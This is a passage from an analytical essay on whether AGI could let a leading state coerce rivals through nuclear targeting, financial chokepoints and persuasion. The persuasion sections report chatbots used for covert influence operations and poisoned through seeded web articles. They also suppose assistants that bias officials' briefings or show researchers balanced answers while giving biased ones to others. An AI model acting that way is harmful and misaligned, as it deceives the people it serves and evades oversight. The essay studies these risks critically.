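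The result would depend partly on geography. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in waters near home, where their own aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help these defenders more than the forces hunting the submarines, because a sensor network is easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near another country's. Attack submarines, which are the best hunters, are also scarce. The United States had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

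A single failure could be enough to ruin the attack, since one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

### Striking in time

A target can keep moving after a satellite sees it. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If the attacker fires five minutes after last seeing a launcher, that sighting is about 35 minutes old when the warhead lands. A launcher moving at 40 km/h could by then be anywhere in an area of about 1,700 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within the invented 3 km radius, the attacker would need about 60 warheads instead of one or two.

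Faster weapons shrink the area an attacker must cover. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes. With the same five-minute-old sighting, the area would be about 314 square kilometres, which about eleven warheads would cover. A weapon that received new positions in flight could reduce the area further, but it would need an unbroken view of the target, a working radio link and the ability to change course at very high speed.

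If the rival's satellites and radars detect the attack during those minutes, it may launch before the first warhead arrives. The leading state could try to break into the rival's warning and command systems. Winter-Levy thinks such cyberattacks might delay retaliation, but he doubts they could prevent it entirely. Governments protect these networks better than almost any others, and some have planned for losing them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

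Missile defence might stop the few missiles that survived, which would make finding only 95 percent of the launchers less of a failure. But if five missiles survived and interceptors stopped each with 80 percent probability, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 67 percent. Real missiles would also release decoys. Fearon adds that a state which feared for its missiles could hide nuclear weapons inside the attacker's territory or on the seabed, and Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

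A state that wanted to coerce a rival with its sensors alone would have to reveal what they could do. It might send the rival's president a list of where every launcher had been at six that morning. The list would be frightening and easy to check, but it would also show the rival's generals which hiding places had failed, and they could move the launchers within hours.

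## Controlling the financial system

Much of a rival's money may be in other countries' banks, where those countries' governments can freeze it. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had legal authority over the institutions that held the money, so they didn't have to break into anything.

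Financial control can mean having legal authority over the banks, currencies and messaging services that others need, trading and forecasting better than anyone else, or secretly breaking into banks and payment systems. AGI would probably improve trading and intrusion the most, but legal authority has the best record of coercing governments. AGI can't create that authority. It wouldn't give Brazil jurisdiction over a bank in New York, for example.

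### How legal authority reaches abroad

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of this power, starting with how networks grow. A bank joins whichever payment network most other banks use, which makes that network more attractive to the next bank, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks but moves no money itself. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

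Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it against other states. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence, and say a government can do it by reading what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or by denying others the use of it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the government's gain as "a bargaining advantage", which is much less than control.

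In 1992 SWIFT refused an international anti-money-laundering body's request for its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. American investigators then secretly used the data for years to trace terrorists' money.

The dollar gives the United States a second chokepoint. A Turkish company that pays a Korean supplier in dollars usually relies on accounts at banks in New York, so the US government can punish foreign banks for transactions that otherwise have little to do with America. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

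AGI would mostly help enforce sanctions. The Treasury office that runs American sanctions has a few hundred staff, while a sanctioned importer can set up a new front company in a day. AGI could compare payment messages with shipping records and company registers, and trace the new company back to its owner. But the importer would have AI too, and could use it to create front companies faster.

The two effects also conflict. A state that cuts off a rival's banks can no longer monitor the payments they used to make through the hub, even with AGI, because the banks no longer send messages there.

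### Iran's two disconnections

Iran lost access to SWIFT in 2012 and again in 2018, with very different results. In 2012, the United States and the European Union acted together. A US Senate committee threatened SWIFT with sanctions in February, and in March the EU banned SWIFT from serving the targeted Iranian banks. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013.

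Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said in July 2015 that a nuclear deal would be "made or broken" by whether the Americans wanted to lift sanctions. Iran agreed that month to limit its nuclear programme, and reconnection to SWIFT was an important part of what it got in return. This is probably the best example of financial coercion working on a government, although the oil embargo makes it impossible to say how much being cut off from SWIFT contributed.

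In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT again. The EU objected, but Farrell and Newman report that SWIFT removed the main Iranian banks anyway. Britain, France and Germany, all rich American allies, then tried to get around the chokepoint by setting up INSTEX, their own payment channel for trade with Iran. Few companies would risk their American business to use it, so it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

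The financial pressure still didn't get the United States what it wanted. Washington now demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether and change its missile programme and foreign policy. Iran instead raised its enrichment level, and by 2024 it was again selling well over a million barrels of oil a day, mostly to China. In June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The pressure was at least as severe as in 2012, but the demands were much larger, and Washington had just withdrawn the relief it had promised Iran.

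### Russia since 2022

Russia was a harder target, with a larger economy and its own nuclear weapons. EU countries hold about €210 billion of Russia's frozen reserves, about €185 billion of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, according to Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă*. Including other sanctioned Russian assets, Euroclear held €204 billion at the end of September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Euroclear хранил на своем балансе 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026).

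The EU made the freeze indefinite in December 2025. Russia still legally owns the assets, but not what Euroclear earns by investing them. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that Euroclear has earned €3.6 billion from them so far in 2026 and has paid the EU €8 billion since July 2024 to support Ukraine.

After the sanctions began, the rouble lost about 40 percent of its value in two weeks, and the IMF predicted that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 percent in 2022. But the central bank doubled its interest rate to 20 percent and restricted transfers abroad, and the rouble recovered by April. The economy shrank by less than 2 percent that year and grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two, before slowing sharply in 2025. Much of the growth was war production, so the sanctions may still have hurt ordinary Russians. But the government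 could still pay for its war, which was continuing in late 2026.

High energy prices helped Russia a great deal. Its current account surplus in 2022 was more than $200 billion, equal to over two-thirds of the reserves it could no longer use. The EU removed several large Russian banks from SWIFT but left Gazprombank connected so that European customers could keep paying for gas.

Other trade moved to new routes, with Russian companies paying through banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf, through intermediaries who charged several percent, and sometimes in cryptocurrency. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from dollars if they helped Russia's war industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then began to delay or refuse Russian payments, because access to dollars was worth more to them than Russian business.

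China's clearing system for yuan, CIPS, offers a partial alternative to the dollar system. Since 2015 it has let banks abroad settle payments in yuan without going through New York. It handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or nearly $100 billion per working day. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars, handles close to twenty times as much. Many CIPS payments still rely on SWIFT for messaging. CIPS works well for a country that sells oil to China and buys Chinese machines with the proceeds, as Russia does, but less well for one that wants to spend the money elsewhere.

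### The most a cut-off is worth

Suppose a rival trades $400 billion a year through the leading state's financial network, roughly what Russia earns from exporting goods. If the leading state cuts it off, it can reroute all of this trade at an extra cost of 5 percent. The cut-off then costs the rival

0.05 × $400 billion = $20 billion a year.

Avoiding the cut-off is therefore worth at most $20 billion a year to the rival, so it will refuse any demand that would cost it more. An AGI that had read all the rival's messages could extract concessions worth close to $20 billion a year, but no more. Russia spends about $150 billion a year on its armed forces, and a government willing to spend that much on a war is unlikely to end it to save $20 billion a year.

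The ceiling rises if some of the trade cannot be rerouted. Suppose a tenth of it, $40 billion, stops, and the rival loses 30 cents of benefit for each dollar of trade that stops. (The tenth and the 30 cents are invented.) That adds $12 billion to the $18 billion the rival pays to reroute the rest, for a total of $30 billion.

AGI could raise the ceiling by making evasion more expensive. If better tracing pushed the rerouting cost from 5 percent to 15 percent, the ceiling on the original $400 billion would rise from $20 billion to $60 billion. But once the rival's companies have found reliable intermediaries and its partners have joined another payment system, the cost might fall to 2 percent, or $8 billion. The leading state's leverage therefore depends on whether its enforcement improves faster than the rival's workarounds, which a rival that expects the cut-off can start developing early.

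The calculation leaves out panic. If depositors empty the banks in the first week, the damage could cost more than a year of extra fees, and the rival's government might make concessions to stop the run. Russia got through its first week with high interest rates and capital controls, but a smaller country with large foreign debts might not.

A rival loses frozen reserves once instead of every year, and they give leverage only while it believes it can get them back. If a rival takes a threat to freeze its reserves seriously, it will move the money. The 2022 freeze was so damaging partly because Russia hadn't expected it, and other governments have now had years to prepare. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, and foreign courts can't reach gold that a country keeps in its own vaults.

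### Why better trading doesn't buy control

An AGI that could predict prices would make money, but its own trades would reduce its profits because large purchases drive up the price. Only some owners will sell at the current price. Once the buyer has bought what they are offering, it has to pay more to the next sellers, and other traders who notice the buying will raise their prices too. By a common rule of thumb, the average extra cost is the asset's normal daily price movement multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume.

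Suppose a share normally moves 2 percent a day, $1 billion of it trades daily, and the AGI knows the price is 1 percent too low. If the AGI buys $250 million worth, a quarter of the day's trading, the extra cost is 2 percent × √0.25, or 1 percent, which cancels its profit. The most profitable order is about $111 million. The extra cost is then about 0.67 percent, which leaves a profit of 0.33 percent, or roughly $370,000.

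The AGI could do this in thousands of markets every day, so the total profit might be large. The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies gives some idea of the scale. Its Medallion fund reportedly earned 66 percent a year before fees for three decades, probably the best record in the industry, yet the firm keeps the fund to around $10 billion and returns the profits to its investors. Over those thirty years the firm made about $100 billion, roughly what the Pentagon spends in six weeks. Rival traders would also have good AI, and as they corrected prices faster, fewer mistakes would be left to exploit.

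Traders have occasionally beaten governments. In September 1992 George Soros's fund bet about $10 billion against the pound, other traders did the same, and Britain had to give up its fixed exchange rate. The bets worked because Britain had promised to buy pounds at a price it couldn't sustain. An AGI might be very good at spotting such promises, but a government can avoid the danger by not making them.

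A government or exchange can also change the rules during an attack. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, and did so four times in March 2020. In March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled within hours on the London Metal Exchange, which then cancelled about $12 billion of that morning's trades. Traders sued over their lost profits, but the English courts ruled against them. Moscow's exchange stopped trading shares for almost a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the government barred foreigners from selling when trading resumed.

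A trader in a rival's markets can collect its winnings only if the rival lets it. The leading state would probably gain more by using AGI's forecasts to plan sanctions than by trading on them. For instance, it could work out which of the rival's banks would run short of foreign currency first.

### Breaking into banks

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank sent fraudulent orders over SWIFT to move its money out of an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a North Korean team. The amounts in the table come from the U.S. indictment, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*, and from a Bengali-language article by bdnews24.com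 (2026).

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Attempted | about 951 |
| Transferred to Sri Lanka, then returned | 20 |
| Transferred to the Philippines | 81 |
| Recovered from the Philippines | about 15 |
| Still missing in November 2026 | 66.4 |

The thieves kept about 7 percent of what they tried to take, and a coincidence stopped them from getting much of the rest. The receiving bank's branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila, and the New York Fed's screening flagged the orders because a sanctioned shipping company was also called Jupiter.

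AGI would make fewer mistakes of this kind, and by 2026 AI models could already take over simulated company networks that nobody was actively defending. But a thief also has to spend the money, and every large transfer ends at a bank that can freeze it. The Manila thieves laundered $81 million through casinos, which could hardly have handled a thousand times as much. Cryptocurrency is easier to move, and in February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. That sum is very useful to a poor state under sanctions, but it is less than a hundredth of what the EU froze by legal order.

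Recovering stolen money takes legal authority too. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from the Philippine bank involved, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). But the bank was in Manila, and Bangladesh was still missing most of the money 14 months later.

A leading state could coerce a rival more effectively by stopping its payments or corrupting its records of who owns what than by stealing from it. Corrupted records would be worse than an outage, because banks might have to check their backups before they could trust any balance. A country can manage for a while without banks. When a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people got by with cash and uncleared cheques, and shopkeepers and publicans knew which customers could be trusted to pay. Coping would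 be much harder in a modern city where most people pay by phone.

Financial regulators began treating AI as a threat to whole banking systems in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of large Wall Street banks and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Discussion of the model dominated that month's IMF meetings in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no framework for governing such models.

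Regulators worry most about software and cloud services that many banks share, because one flaw could disable many banks at once. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* reports the IMF's view that AI cyber attacks could disrupt payments and leave institutions short of cash or insolvent. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, a body of regulators and finance officials from the G20 countries, wrote to the G20's finance ministers. He called cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for global finance and asked firms to prepare for several of them failing together (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The Financial Stability Board (2026) also wants banks to be able to recover quickly and authorities to support the safe release of new models.

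European regulators also received a warning in December. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. All these warnings are about what could happen. Euroclear is an obvious target, but its chief executive told a Belgian newspaper that it had not suffered a cyberattack so far, according to Mediafax.

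The distribution of Mythos Preview may matter more to the dominance argument than the warnings. By May about 40 organisations had it, mostly American ones such as JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic had agreed not to share it more widely after a request from the White House, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). A government with influence over the leading AI company can thus affect whose banks can repair their systems first. However, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board's members, who include Chinese officials.

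### What the leading state has at risk

A financial hub attracts retaliation. *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages over the frozen assets, and that Euroclear has sued Russia's central bank in Belgium to block the ruling. In its October 2026 results, Euroclear reported €233 million in direct costs from sanctions and Russian countermeasures, according to The Kyiv Independent, though its earnings on the frozen assets can cover that. It would face a bigger problem if the EU gave the assets to Ukraine, because it would still owe Russia the money. Its chief executive says this would bankrupt Euroclear unless someone else took over the debt.

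China could do far more damage in return than Russia could. Its goods trade is worth about $6 trillion a year, so by the same 5 percent calculation a cut-off would cost it $300 billion a year. But the countries imposing the cut-off would be among its largest customers, and their factories rely on Chinese parts. China also owns hundreds of billions of dollars of American government debt. The United States could freeze those bonds, but that would show every other foreign lender that it might do the same to them. American banks would also be open to attack by China, which JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) predicts will develop AI comparable to Mythos.

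As with the American bans on ZTE and Huawei, each use of a hub gives other countries a reason to leave it. They have been slow to leave because a bank that leaves first has hardly anyone to trade with. The dollar's share of the world's foreign reserves has fallen from about 70 percent in 2000 to under 60 percent, and most of that decline came before 2022.

All this assumes that the leading state controls a hub. Farrell and Newman name only the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China as able to coerce others in this way, and the EU and the United States have usually needed each other's help. If India or Japan got AGI first, it would have to rely mostly on trading profits and intrusion. AGI could quickly write the software for a new payment system, but foreigners would use it only if they wanted the country's currency and trusted its courts. The state might speed up adoption by selling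 access to its AGI only in its own currency, much as oil sales have supported demand for dollars. Even then, foreign companies would need years to build up balances large enough for the state to gain leverage by threatening to freeze them.

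## Persuading foreign publics and officials

A state uses persuasion to change what a rival wants, whereas freezing the rival's money only penalizes defiance. If foreign voters or ministers came to agree with the leading state about a dispute, that state wouldn't have to threaten anybody.

Great powers have long tried to sway foreign publics and officials. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened for one side, and estimated that intervention raised that side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average. Those interventions included money, promises and public threats as well as propaganda.

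To change a rival's policy with messages alone, a state has to produce the messages, choose an audience, reach it, change its beliefs, get it to act, and hope that those actions change the rival's policy. AI has made messages very cheap to produce, and experiments show that it can change beliefs. There is much less evidence that it can reach people who haven't agreed to talk to it, and hardly any about its effect on state policy.

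### Producing messages and choosing targets

Before the 2016 US election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans online. The company had hundreds of employees. Its operations in several countries cost more than $1.25 million a month, according to the US indictment of its staff. Language models can now do most of the writing. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) puts the computing cost of a persuasive AI conversation at about five cents.

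The safeguards on commercial models don't stop them from making ordinary political arguments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants, in which researchers asked four models to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage. None of the models refused in any conversation. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the human wrote 68.

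In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The documents describe a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles, chooses targets and writes messages to suit each person. GoLaxy had reportedly worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had files on 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the account. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what its messages achieved, and in 2024 Taiwan elected Lai Ching-te, the presidential candidate Beijing most opposed.

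Detailed profiles of people may not make messages to them much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of tailoring arguments to people's demographics and stated views, and found that tailoring added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. AGI with access to someone's private messages would know far more about that person than these models did, so a larger gain is possible, but nobody has tested this.

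### Reaching people

Russia's posts in 2016 reached many people but seem to have changed very little. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the campaign and compared their answers with what had appeared in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the people who saw the most were strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

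In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and changes in attitudes or votes. Their study was observational, so it can't rule out a small effect. It covered only Twitter and left out the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, which may have mattered more.

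In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its models, none of which scored above 2 on an impact scale from 1 to 6. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts and decide when each should comment or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. These companies can report only the operations they catch using their own models, so their reports might not include better-run campaigns.

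A fake account that holds conversations could be more effective than one that posts slogans. Covert operations reportedly use such accounts already (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). But the target has to keep replying for several minutes.

Getting people to talk to a persuasive AI probably costs much more than running it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that AI conversations would cost $48 per vote gained if each conversation had a 5 percent chance of gaining one. That is $2.40 per conversation, of which the AI accounts for only five cents. It estimates that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per vote, since a thousand views of an advertisement cost $50 and about one view in 2,000 changes a vote. On these figures, AI persuasion costs about half as much as advertising, which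 is a useful but limited advantage.

Some people will resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue on which they disagreed with the campaign. It reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. A covert operation can avoid these penalties only until people discover it.

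### Changing beliefs

Once people talk to an AI, it can change their minds more than political advertising usually does. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original effect. The participants were paid volunteers, although they could leave after two exchanges and most stayed longer.

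Voters were harder to move on candidates they already knew. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, put the effect at 2 to 3 points, with about a third of it left a month later. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters by 1.51, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. (Smithsonian magazine gives the second figure as more than two.)

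The same team found shifts of around ten points among opposition supporters in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. About one in ten respondents in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). However, stated intentions may not match how people vote, and Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

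The effect also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. People had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. If familiarity explains the difference, AI will be least persuasive on the questions that matter most to a leading state, such as whether a country should give up territory or an ally, because people already have strong views about them.

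The best comparison of AI with human persuaders comes from the 2026 study by Oxford and AISI, in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These people had agreed to take part but did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them.

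| Persuader | Number tested | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not they were true. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims barely affected whether they thought their partner had lied.

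Most of the effect of these conversations faded. Among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might make the change last, but the researchers did not test this.

Having the best AI may not give a state much of an advantage in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add just under 5 points. They also had a small open model write at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and used another model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, the same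 as that of a far larger commercial model from 2024. A rival could do this without AGI. AGI might discover a much better way of persuading people, but the experiments give no particular reason to expect one.

### From beliefs to behaviour

A foreign government gains little from people who agree with it but do nothing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether AI can get people to act. The researchers paid 14,779 British adults to take part, and most of them talked to an AI about a real petition. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. The AI raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

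In these conversations, presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A foreign state might therefore find it easier to get a rival's existing peace movement to protest than to persuade its hawks to oppose war.

The AI in the 2026 contest with human persuaders also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

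All of these actions took little effort and carried little risk. A person who joins an illegal strike or refuses to report for military service may lose a job or go to prison, and no experiment has tested whether AI can persuade anyone to do that. The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that any message can make people act against their core interests. Still, a foreign state may not need people to take such risks. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency used two fake Facebook groups to call opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and dozens of Americans came and shouted at each other. The rallies had no known effect on American policy.

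### When a small shift decides an election

Suppose persuasive conversations reach 20 percent of a country's voters and move them 3 points on average. National opinion moves by

0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points,

or 0.3 if half the effect fades before election day.

If 0.6 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 1.2 points. A shift of that size against Trump in 2016 would have reversed his wins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than 0.8 points, and he would have lost the presidency. A shift half as large would have reversed only Michigan, and he would still have won. The presidential elections of 2000 and 2020 also depended on states with margins below one point, so a foreign state that could reliably shift this many votes might choose an American president from time to time.

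The assumptions are generous, though. A three-point shift on a rating scale won't make 3 percent of people change their votes if most of them only become a little less enthusiastic. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so reaching 20 percent of them would take 31 million conversations. At $2.40 each, these would cost only $74 million, but it is hard to see how a foreign state could persuade that many people to discuss politics with a stranger. The domestic campaigns would also be using AI on the same voters. If the effect faded as much as it did in the 2026 study, conversations held many months before the election would move national opinion by less than 0.1 points. The state would therefore have to hold most of them in the final weeks, when platforms and officials are looking hardest for interference.

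Even if the leading state decided another country's election, it would not control that country. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had wanted Donald Trump to win in 2016. The next year the Senate voted 98 to 2 for new sanctions on Russia, and Trump's government approved the sale of anti-tank missiles to Ukraine, which Barack Obama had refused to provide. A president has to deal with a legislature, courts, allies and his own party, and may change his mind. The leading state would also have to get its preferred candidate elected again at the next election.

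Persuading 0.6 percent of a country's citizens would also do very little without a competitive election to influence, unless those citizens held powerful positions, as generals do. China and North Korea have no competitive national elections, and in Russia the authorities keep serious opponents off the ballot.

### A few officials

In countries where a few people make the decisions, it would make more sense to target them than the public. An AI could learn their habits, quarrels and secrets from intercepted communications. Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI could transform international security most acutely through information. Her examples include a fake that alters the information reaching intelligence analysts or a president's staff. If such fakes were common, leaders might also stop trusting reliable sources.

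People have already tried cruder impersonations. In September 2024 someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister held a video call with Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. In 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing to contact three foreign ministers, among others, apparently without success. But criminals persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million after a video call in which all his colleagues were fake. An official who can act alone and in a hurry is probably the easiest to deceive.

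Honest-looking argument may work less well on officials than on the public. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage came from sending long messages to strangers with 15 minutes to spare, while a defence minister has little time and staff who will argue back. The AI's advantage over humans was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI might not outdo a persuader whom the audience knows and trusts. Ministers usually take advice from such people, so a leading state might do better to persuade them than to persuade the minister directly.

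Blackmail requires a secret, and it gets riskier as the number of targets grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that each official the AI approaches has a 5 percent chance of giving in and, independently, a 10 percent chance of reporting the approach. If the AI approaches 100 officials, about five will give in, but the chance that nobody reports it is only about 1 in 38,000. If it approaches ten, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gives in and a 35 percent chance that nobody reports it. AI's ability to contact everyone at once is very useful for reaching voters, but using it to blackmail officials would soon expose the operation.

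A blackmailed official could pass on secrets, hold up a purchase or leave a warning out of a report. He would find it much harder to make his government surrender something important, because his colleagues would want to know why. In a dictatorship fewer people need to agree, so each is more useful to a blackmailer, but their own security service is probably watching them.

### Influence through AI assistants

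A state whose companies run the assistants that foreigners use already has an audience abroad. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone has access to persuasive AI, power could go to its suppliers, who can decide which positions their models argue for. A government with authority over a supplier could make that decision instead.

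Experiments with simulated assistants suggest that biased answers can shift voters' preferences. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* included an experiment with 1,138 eligible American voters and a simulated personal assistant. In a later set of experiments, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* used a voice assistant called Dyslexa, which favoured one of two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2019 election. Participants chose questions from a list, and their preferences shifted further as they heard more biased answers. Many may have known little about the candidates beyond the short biographies they had just read. Biased answers about a politician people see on television every night would probably have less effect.

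Some AI assistants already show national bias. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center may itself be biased, since the US is competing with China, but anyone can check a Chinese model for bias by asking it about Tiananmen Square.

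Crude bias is easy to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. An assistant that told the truth but regularly left out one side's best argument would be harder to detect. Researchers could ask it the same questions thousands of times and compare the answers with those of other assistants. But a company that runs a closed model on its own computers could give balanced answers to the researchers and biased ones to a few thousand civil servants.

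A state can also try to influence assistants it doesn't own by filling the web with articles for them to find. A Russian network called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024, and in March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later academic test found such claims repeated in only about 5 percent of answers, mostly to obscure questions that few reliable articles covered.

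Assistants could influence a government most directly when its officials use them. If a ministry let foreign AGI draft its briefings, the AGI could leave out an option or make it look more expensive than it was, swaying the minister without any open argument. This seems a more plausible way to influence policy than millions of conversations with voters, but it works only on a government careless enough to use a rival's AI for its analysis. Several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of its becoming popular in early 2025.

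### Defences and closed networks

In nearly all of these experiments, only one side argued. A rival government, its opposition parties and its newspapers can all use AI to argue back, and they don't have to hide who they are. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent for at least two months. So AI can also correct some of the false beliefs it spreads, if the people who hold them agree to talk to it.

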